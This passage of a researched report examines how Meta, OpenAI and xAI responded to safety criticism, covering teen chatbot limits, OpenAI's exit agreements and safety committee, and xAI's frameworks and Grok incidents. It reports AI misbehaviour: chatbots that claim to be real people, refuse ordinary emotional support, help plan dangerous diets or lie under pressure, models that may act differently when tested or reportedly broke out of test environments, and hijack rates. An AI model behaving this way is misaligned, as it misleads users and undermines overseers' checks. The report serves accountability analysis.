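On 23 January 2026, before its promised parental controls were ready, Meta went further and announced that it would stop all teenagers worldwide from using its AI characters until it had built a new version. It said the new version would give people "an even better experience", which explains why it was rebuilding the characters but not why only teenagers lost the old ones. Meta's other reason was that the parental controls would apply to the new version, which makes some sense because it would not have to build them twice.

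Legal pressure is at least as plausible a cause of the pause. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) pointed to investigations by the US Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general, and to a child-safety lawsuit by New Mexico that was due for trial in early February. The pause also came five months after the Reuters story, so it is hard to attribute it directly to the story, although the story helped bring on some of the official scrutiny.

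The pause demanded more of Meta than rewriting a rule, and outsiders could check it by opening a teenager's account. Meta's notice of the pause was still up in July 2026. By November the pause had lasted less than a year, and under its terms it will end when the new characters arrive.

Meta then added the tools for parents in stages. From April 2026, parents supervising a teenager's account could see the topics the teenager had raised with Meta AI in the past seven days, at first in the US, UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil (Meta, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). In July, Meta said it would alert parents if a chat suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October, it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents again see topics but not conversations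 (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

A list of topics shows parents what their teenager asked but not how the chatbot replied, so parents cannot use it to check whether Meta's chatbots follow the new rules. There is still a good case for keeping the conversations private, since a teenager may be asking about trouble at home.

The limits also depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Meta says it applies them to anyone it suspects is under 18, whatever birth date they gave. However, Meta used its age-estimation system on Instagram only in the United States, the European Union and Brazil until November 2026, when it began a worldwide expansion, according to Engadget's *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* (2026). Teenagers elsewhere who had claimed to be adults may have escaped the limits until then.

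### How the chatbots behaved

The best independent evidence is Common Sense Media's assessment, for which testers used accounts with teenage birth dates on Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. It came out two weeks after the Reuters story and a day before the interim limits, so it shows how the chatbots behaved after the fixes that followed the spring reports and provides a baseline for judging later fixes.

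Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* found the system "much better" at filtering sexual content for teenage accounts than before those repairs. The system still let some explicit role-play through and missed a non-explicit description of grooming by an adult. A filter that depends on explicit words will tend to miss grooming, which often avoids them. The group recommended replacing it with one that considers context.

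The chatbots' behaviour had therefore improved while a rule permitting romantic conversations was still in force or had only just ended. Companies are usually criticised for having policies that are better than their practice. Meta had apparently tightened its filters in response to the spring's bad press without reconciling them with the standards its trainers used.

Meta's chatbots did much worse on subjects that had received less press attention. They often gave no crisis information to test accounts that disclosed self-harm, and they helped plan dangerous diets. They also refused some ordinary requests for emotional support, and some characters insisted they were real people. Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use the product. The group campaigns for children's safety online and launched a petition against Meta's AI companions alongside the report, so its finding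 that the sexual-content filters had improved is more credible.

There is little evidence from after August 2025. Nelson (2026), in *Is Meta AI Safe for Kids?*, set up one fake teenage account and reported inappropriate content, dangerous responses and faulty filters. She wrote for BrightCanary, which sells software for monitoring children's phones and so benefits when parents worry. Her test shows that failures were still possible in January 2026, but not whether they had become rarer. A proper comparison would repeat Common Sense Media's tests on the newer system with the same prompts.

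According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, Meta has run such tests on other companies' chatbots. It paid hundreds of contractors to pose as under-18s and question ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI about suicide, drugs and sex, in a project that was active as late as April 2026. Meta called this routine safety work. If it has run the same tests on its own chatbots since it changed the rules, it does not appear to have published the results.

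### Who let the rule through

Meta has offered little explanation of how its staff came to approve the passage. They may have read it and wrongly judged it acceptable. Or, as the remark about stray annotations suggests, someone may have added the text and the reviewers may have signed off 200 pages without noticing it, which would make the review a ceremony of the kind that Meyer and Rowan described. Deleting the passage fixes neither problem. The first needs a remedy such as different reviewers, and the second needs one such as tighter control over edits.

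Senator Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft of Meta's chatbot standards and said he intended to learn who had approved them and how long they had been in effect. Senator Markey also wrote to Meta, asking how staff add examples to the standards and whether the people who red-team the chatbots use them. Meta does not appear to have answered either senator publicly.

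The decision may also have come from above the reviewers. Documents made public in January 2026 in New Mexico's lawsuit indicate that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. The state chose which documents to file, so they may be incomplete. But they fit a report, cited in Belanger's (2025) *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, that Zuckerberg had pushed for more engaging chatbots. If the chief executive has overruled safety staff on whether children may use a product, reviewing the rules for that product more carefully will have limited effect.

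In April 2026 Meta announced an AI Wellbeing Expert Council, made up of members of three existing advisory groups and new specialists in responsible AI. Meta's teams meet with it regularly to describe new products for teenagers and get feedback, and it has already advised on the parents' topic lists. Meta does not say that the council can stop a launch or that it helps approve the content standards. The child-safety settlement that Meta reached with US states in August 2026 may provide a stronger check. It requires Meta to hire an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to talk to the states' attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). However, the lawsuit was about the design of Facebook and Instagram, and the auditor may never look at the chatbots' rules.

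## OpenAI's exit agreements and safety committee after the 2024 departures

In response to criticism, OpenAI released most of its former employees on 23 May 2024 from contract terms that forbade them to criticise it, and five days later it set up a committee to oversee safety. Former staff could see for themselves whether they had been released, but people outside the company could not check the committee's work because it has always worked in private.

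### Sutskever and Leike leave

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. Hetzner (2024) quotes him as confident that the company would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as smart as any person) "that is both safe and beneficial". Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week and, unlike Sutskever, criticised the company. On 17 May he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

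At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. By August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher among them and a critic of the company, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to Fortune (2024).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They did not address his complaint about computing power.

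### What leavers had to sign

On the day of Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

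These terms could keep safety lapses quiet as well as protect OpenAI's image. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traces the agreements back to at least 2017 and notes that signatories faced unlimited liability for harming the company's finances or reputation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the provision on cancelling equity dated from 2019, according to a Vox passage that Hasnain quotes.

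Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" in the job. He said former employees worried about what they had signed could contact him and he would fix it.

The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked company documents that made the apology harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put departing employees' equity at risk, and that some employees had been given only a week to decide. One letter, signed by Kwon, told departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so the signatures do not prove that Altman lied. Kwon's position was more awkward because the letter he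 signed stated the threat explicitly.

### What OpenAI cancelled and what it kept

Altman and other executives took questions from staff about the contracts that same Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the non-solicitation terms (which usually bar recruiting former colleagues), according to the CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork, and told CNBC that the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be".

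OpenAI did not release former employees from non-disparagement terms that were "mutual", where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. This exception is defensible because cancelling the whole agreement would also remove the employee's protection. But departing employees with the most bargaining power are the most likely to have obtained such a promise, and they often know the most. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees, and OpenAI did not publicly disclose how many remained bound.

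Two other restrictions may have survived. OpenAI's statement did not mention the confidentiality duties that are standard at technology companies, so a former employee could call the company reckless but might still be unable to give the details. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* notes that OpenAI had threatened to block sales of vested equity as well as to cancel it. The sentences Bloomberg and CNBC quoted from the letter rule out cancellation but do not mention sales.

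The evidence that publicity caused the reversal is strong, but OpenAI may already have planned to drop the provision, since Kwon told staff that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. On Saturday, Altman was offering to help people who contacted him individually. By Thursday, after a second article and a difficult staff meeting, OpenAI was writing to former employees unprompted. An earlier plan to drop the provision would not explain why the offer grew so much in five days. Publicity probably led OpenAI to release people who had already signed, and at the very least it sped up the change for future leavers.

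The new exit terms seem to have lasted, since former employees have continued to criticize OpenAI publicly. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher, accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting the history of its own safety work, Fortune (2025) reported. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Robinson's case is the better evidence because he left more than two years after the reversal, which was supposed to cover future leavers like him. Kokotajlo's public criticism in June 2024 is weak evidence because he had refused to sign the exit agreement.

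However, public criticism from some former employees does not show that all of them are free to criticize the company. Someone still bound by a mutual agreement would stay silent, and so would someone with no complaints. This is why the title of the post on OpenAI's agreements mentions "canaries". If former employees who are free to speak say so publicly, readers can at least wonder about those who do not.

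The reversal also did not protect the jobs of current employees who speak out. In October 2026 OpenAI parted with three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In September each had posted publicly about the dangers of the most advanced AI or in favour of slowing it. They had also written to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to halt work on models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that their safety concerns had anything to do with the decision and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, a Greek report based on CNBC's. The three published their letter on X, which would have been risky under the old exit terms.

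### A committee with the chief executive on it

OpenAI's board announced a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's posts. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it with Altman and two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of safety systems, security and alignment research (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board.

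Morris (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman had dismantled one safety team and would now lead another with the same mandate. That is a little unfair, because Taylor chaired the committee, and it was never meant to do research as the Superalignment team had. The criticism of the committee's membership was sound, though, because six of its nine members ran the company or the departments whose work they were reviewing.

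OpenAI published the results on 16 September. In OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company adopted recommendations in five areas:

- independent governance for safety and security;
- stronger security, with tighter limits on who inside the company can see what and more staff for round-the-clock monitoring;
- more openness about safety work;
- more work with outside organisations, including the American and British AI safety institutes;
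- a single safety framework for model launches, with "clearly defined success criteria" that the committee would approve.

Most of these commitments are hard to check. OpenAI said it would "look for more ways" to explain its safety work and "explore more opportunities" for independent testing, and a company can do either without anything changing. OpenAI did not publish the success criteria with the announcement.

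OpenAI's safety committee became an oversight body of the board, and Altman left it, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. All four sat on OpenAI's board and none was an executive, so they were independent of its management but not of its board.

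The committee also gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with a safety concern. Altman still had some say, because OpenAI gave the committee this oversight "along with the full board", of which he was a member. The change still met the most obvious objection to the May version. Criticism may well have prompted it, although OpenAI presented it as the committee's own recommendation.

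### The committee in the 2025 restructuring

Thirteen months later, the committee became part of a legal settlement over OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) controlled by its nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in October 2025 after OpenAI agreed that decisions about safety would come before financial considerations. Kolter's oversight was a key part of the agreements. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that California's agreement named only him and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend every meeting of the for-profit board, but he is not a member of it.

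This made the committee much harder to abolish quietly. Until then OpenAI could have dissolved it as easily as it had dissolved the Superalignment team, risking only more bad press. After the agreements it would also have had to answer to two state attorneys general. Regulators therefore did more than critics to make the remedy last, though criticism had probably helped create the committee.

The agreements did not settle how much power the committee has. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release. That autumn, Kolter told the Associated Press that it could "do things like request delays of model releases", a weaker claim, though he may have been speaking loosely to a reporter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the for-profit company's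 actions, including the right to halt a release.

By September 2026 the committee had existed for more than two years, and its remit covered all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the committee that month. The committee is therefore a durable remedy, though this does not show whether it has changed any decision.

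### Has it ever stopped a release?

There is almost no public evidence that the committee has used its power. OpenAI has said that the committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

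The release decisions of 2026 were much more contentious and should have given the committee plenty of work. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, which required stronger safeguards before release under the company's framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model, saying in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections. At the end of the month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

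That last decision is the clearest recent case of OpenAI putting safety ahead of a launch, but the company did not credit the committee with it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits that users set (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In November OpenAI described its release process at length in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), writing that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. "May be" is a surprisingly loose description of when the committee gets involved, given that its main power is to stop launches.

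The committee's public silence has several possible explanations, which outsiders would find hard to tell apart. The committee may have approved every release because every release was sound, or it may have sent models back for more work without anyone outside hearing of it. Staff may fix problems early because they know Kolter will ask about them, which would be the best outcome. The committee may also simply accept what management tells it.

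### Why the letter is easier to credit

OpenAI's letter to former staff was dated and had fixed wording, and hundreds of potential readers had a reason to check it. If OpenAI had later cancelled someone's equity, that person could have taken the letter to a court or a newspaper. The change was also complete once OpenAI had made it, so the only thing left to monitor was what new leavers had to sign.

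The safety committee has to review each new model, and its work is useful when it stops a release or delays it by, say, a month. Its members depend on what the company tells them, which may be wrong. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports an example from the sworn testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, which became public in May 2026. She said Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Her account comes from a lawsuit and concerns a different board, made up of insiders. Management would find it harder to bypass the present committee, which reports to directors, but the committee would still have to find out that there was something to review.

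Staff will speak more freely if the committee's proceedings are private, and a discussion of how someone might misuse a model shouldn't be published. But OpenAI could still disclose each year how many releases the committee had reviewed and how many it had delayed, without naming a model or describing a weakness.

OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four research organisations to examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports, so readers will be able to notice if they don't appear. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove findings because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's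 pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees.

### The 20% pledge

Neither remedy addressed Leike's complaint that his team could not get enough computing power. When OpenAI launched the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. "Compute" here means the specialised chips needed to train and run AI models.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to the computing power it was promised. It received a much smaller share through the quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budget rounds. Five of his sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. If so, the conflict over Altman's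 dismissal does not explain the broken promise. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team's share had been about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The pledge is ambiguous enough that OpenAI could argue it hasn't broken it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A share of 1–2% would fall short under the first two readings but be on schedule under the third, which gives OpenAI until July 2027 to deliver the rest. Readers of the 2023 announcement would not have understood it that way, and OpenAI has since disbanded the team that would have used the chips.

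Keeping the promise would now take a fairly small share of OpenAI's computing power, because the promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, and it has bought a great deal more since. OpenAI created a new safety committee after the criticism, but it does not appear to have renewed the pledge or published an account of what it spent. None of the committee's five recommendations covered computing power, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

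### Two more teams disbanded

In October 2024, five weeks after the committee's recommendations came out, Brundage resigned and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team. The team had advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for more powerful AI. OpenAI has not re-established it.

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, nine days after the recommendations, with Joshua Achiam in charge. By early 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it, moved its seven staff to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam had left the company by August. Of the three teams, its loss probably mattered least for safety. An OpenAI spokesperson described it as a support unit that explained the company's purpose to employees and the public (dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering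 the company's mission to the world*), whereas the Superalignment team had been doing technical research.

### The case for spreading safety work across teams

OpenAI's answer to all three closures is that safety work continued elsewhere in the company. In a statement on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike's posts, OpenAI (2024) said this work "has always happened across OpenAI". When it published the committee's recommendations that September, it said it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI told reporters in 2026 that the Mission Alignment staff were doing similar work in other roles and that such changes were routine in a fast-moving company.

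The history of the Superalignment team lends this some support. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and that without him nobody could make the team's case. A separate team can easily be denied resources. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model are better placed to find a fault before launch, and they do not need a special budget to test it. Altman and Brockman made a similar argument in their reply to Leike, calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing of models under development.

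The weakness of the argument is that some safety research isn't needed for any particular launch. The Superalignment team was meant to work out how to control systems that didn't exist yet, and a product team has little reason to use chips for that. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a related point to Fortune in 2025, when OpenAI seemed to be relying less on theory and more on testing. He agreed that testing was useful but found it strange to give up another tool. He also warned that releasing models and learning from the results works best when each model differs only slightly from the last.

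Spreading safety work across the company also makes it impossible for outsiders to measure it or notice if it shrinks. When there was a team of 25 with a promised share of the chips, they could ask what had happened to it. Repeated reorganizations carry a further risk, as Ali and colleagues found among ethics staff at other companies.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence on OpenAI's side. Jain, who explained it, ran a safety group inside the company's normal release process, which is where OpenAI says safety work belongs. But Jain was new to the post. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, left in the summer of 2026, as did the head of ethics and a former leader of the safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios' sources described that summer's executive departures as a whole as an overdue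 removal of underperforming leaders. Axios also cites a *Wired* report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation when those models were found to have broken out of their test environments.

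## xAI's safety documents and Grok's repeated failures

Before August 2025 xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023 to build the chatbot Grok, had published no model cards and only a draft of a safety framework. A year later it had published three frameworks and at least seven model cards. But Grok repeatedly produced harmful content. In May 2025 it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, in July it praised Adolf Hitler, and from late December it turned photographs of real people into sexualised images on a huge scale.

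All three failures happened on X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. Grok also has its own app and website, but on X any user can tag its account in a post and get a public reply.

### A draft framework and a missed date

xAI signed the Seoul commitments, so it owed a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. On 10 February, as the summit opened, xAI (2025) posted a draft that it expected to apply to "future models not currently in development", and promised an updated version within three months. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025) listed xAI, with Meta and Mistral AI, among the companies that had not met every part of the Seoul promise.

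Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI's three-month deadline passed on 10 May without an update. xAI had reissued the draft with the date 20 February, but even counting from then, the final version, dated 20 August, was three months late.

The draft covered only models "not currently in development." In a later disclosure about training data, xAI said that training for Grok 4 began around September 2024. Read literally, the draft therefore never applied to Grok 4, the company's flagship release of 2025. xAI might reply that the date refers to an early stage of training that several models shared. But a commitment that excludes every model already in development is weak when a model takes a year to build.

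The draft also left its limits unspecified. In the 20 February copy, xAI (2025) wrote "X%" beside each test, followed by an example in brackets. The table compares some of these examples with the scores Grok 4 later achieved with its safeguards removed.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory problems) | 15% | 60% |
| BioLP-bench (mistakes in biology protocols) | 20% | 47% |
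| WMDP, biology questions | 65% | 87% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity questions | 50% | 79% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% |

These scores don't prove that xAI broke its own rule. The limits were only examples, and by xAI's own account, OpenAI's older GPT-4 had scored above them on both sets of WMDP questions. xAI may therefore have meant the limits for a model with its safeguards on, which would refuse many of the questions. The draft did not specify whether safeguards should be on, and the final version replaced these limits with a different kind.

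### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the posts about Hitler, with no system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that it had not published safety results for earlier versions either. xAI did not answer her questions about whether a card existed or would appear.

Researchers at rival laboratories were unusually direct in their criticism. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a card "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, and both men's employers gain when xAI looks careless, but anyone could see that there was no card.

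Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders had only his word for it. If he was right, xAI had run the tests but failed to publish them.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release, or almost twice as long as Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its most important finding concerned biology. Grok 4 scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists average about 22%, and xAI had put narrow filters on all its products to block help with biological weapons. xAI also admitted that previous Groks had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity".

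The card describes Grok 4 as it stood in August. xAI wrote that "as of this writing" it had added instructions telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and with these in place Grok answered almost no such requests. The card contains no comparable figures for the model people were using in July. xAI also cited "third-party testing" as evidence that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, but did not name the tester.

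Criticism more plausibly explains xAI's model card than its framework. xAI had been promising a framework since February, but it had announced no plan for a card and had ignored a reporter who asked about one. The card may instead have been a response to European law. The EU's new duties had begun to apply less than three weeks before the card appeared, and xAI stated in the card that it covered the versions of Grok sold in the EU.

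### Two numerical limits

On the same day as the card, xAI (2025) published its final Risk Management Framework. It covers malicious use, mainly help with weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. For each category, it sets one numerical threshold that a model must meet before xAI deploys it.

For malicious use, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in a set that xAI wrote with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. For loss of control, it must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of about 1,000 questions.

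In MASK, a tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a lie, such as acting as a restaurant's publicist when a customer asks about a failed hygiene inspection. The tester then asks for the same fact neutrally, to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so dodging the question does not count as a lie.

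Critics first objected to the 50% limit, which allows a model to lie under pressure on almost half the questions. Because evasions don't count as lies, the model could pass without answering the other half honestly.

The more serious objection is that MASK measures the wrong kind of dishonesty. It mostly tests whether a model will lie because its instructions push it to, but people who worry about loss of control fear a system that hides aims of its own. Such a system could do well on MASK, especially if it recognised the test. xAI conceded in the same document that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

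The limit on weapons questions is more sensible, but xAI did not say whether it applied when users try to get around the safeguards. The August framework is weaker than the February draft in one respect. In the draft, xAI wrote that safeguards were adequate "only if" a model scored within its limits. In the framework, it wrote that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on test scores, and that the benefits of a release could outweigh the risk identified in a test.

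Even a crude number has some value in a safety framework, because outsiders can compare it with published results. Most developers' frameworks contain few such figures. xAI's contained one, and six days later a published result failed to meet it.

### Models over the limit

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
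| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company's new programming model lied more often than Grok 4 but did not mention the limit. xAI argued that the result raised no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. Earlier in the card, xAI had explained that it ran the general tests because people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot.

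xAI might have appealed to the clause that lets benefits outweigh a test result, and there was a reasonable case to make, since the model was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous capability xAI measured. It would have had to say openly that it was making an exception. xAI behaved here much like the invented developer Birch, whose new policy made its first breach easy to spot.

The next model exceeded the limit in one of its two modes. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can reply faster by skipping reasoning (working through a problem before it answers). The figures in the table come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, Microsoft's page for its cloud customers, which lists reasoning and instructions to be honest as the remedies for the higher rate. A customer who chose the model for speed would have turned reasoning off.

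Both versions of Grok 4.1 scored just under the limit, and both did worse than Grok 4. A score of 49% from 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three points either way, so one run could not show whether the model was really under the limit. Sycophancy also rose, from 7% to 19% with reasoning and to 23% without it.

In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI reported for the first time how well its filters caught restricted questions. The filters missed 3% of direct biology questions, within the 5% limit, and 20% when the question came with an attempt to manipulate the system. The model may answer fewer questions than these figures suggest, since it can refuse a question that gets past the filters.

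xAI also corrected a mistake that nobody outside could have found. Its earlier cards had described a test of refusals in six languages, but an error in the settings meant that it had run only the English prompts. A company that wanted documents purely for show would have had little reason to admit this.

### The frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026

xAI's framework dated 30 December (xAI, 2025) kept both limits. In it, xAI wrote that it complied with California's disclosure law, which took effect two days later. xAI also adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and required the staff responsible for particular risks to carry out periodic audits. The framework did not address Grok Code Fast 1 or explain how xAI would handle another model over the limit.

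In a paragraph first published in August, xAI cited Grok's presence on X as an example of good risk management, because the company could watch public conversations and respond rapidly to problems. When xAI reissued that paragraph at the end of December, Grok was publicly producing sexualised images of people on X, and X took more than a week to restrict the feature. The framework concerns catastrophes, and this was a different kind of problem. But a framework with no provision for Grok's most damaging failures is a poor guide to whether xAI has them under control.

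xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, is the most thorough of the cards that followed that winter's scandal. It covers an automated audit in which a program puts the model in invented situations to see whether it will sabotage its operators or help with misuse. Outside testers had examined an early version, though xAI neither named them nor gave their results. The model validated users' delusions in 2% of tests, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1.

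Some results were worse than those in the card for Grok 4. Attempts to hijack the model while it was carrying out a task succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% in Grok 4's card, and it carried out 30% of explicitly malicious tasks, up from 14%. xAI did not print the older figures alongside the new ones, so readers had to compare the cards to notice. It wrote that its safety training could "greatly improve" the system's resistance to attack. The tests may have been set up differently, but xAI did not offer that explanation.

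The card also reports no test of whether Grok 4.20 will make sexual images of real people, the issue in the January scandal. xAI does note that on its website and on X, the model can generate images through Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator.

The next framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, dropped both numerical limits, so Grok Code Fast 1 would not have broken any stated limit under it. It also dropped the names of all the tests, and xAI (2026) did not explain either change. The document borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice and covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Some of its commitments are firmer than before. xAI promises a full assessment of its models at least once a year, requires evaluation before public release, and undertakes to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. But xAI decides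 what is acceptable, and outsiders can no longer tell from a model's card whether it exceeds a limit.

xAI has done better at publishing cards on time. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August 2026, the day the model came out, and when xAI corrected its results on MASK and on self-harm five days later, it listed the corrections at the front. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has separate sections on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. For its language models, then, xAI has kept up for about a year a practice it did not have in July 2025. Grok Imagine still had no card when researchers audited image generators in 2026.

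Despite these documents, xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the AI Safety Index, one of the industry's main scorecards, in July 2026 and received a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### "White genocide" and "MechaHitler"

Grok's political failures came mainly from its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before every conversation. Changing a system prompt is quick because it means editing a few sentences of English, not retraining the model. A bad edit also takes effect immediately for every user.

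On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering questions on X about baseball, television and other subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted. The next day xAI said that someone had bypassed its usual review and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

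It was the second such explanation in three months. In February, users had found an instruction in Grok 3's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and a senior xAI engineer said an employee had added it without asking.

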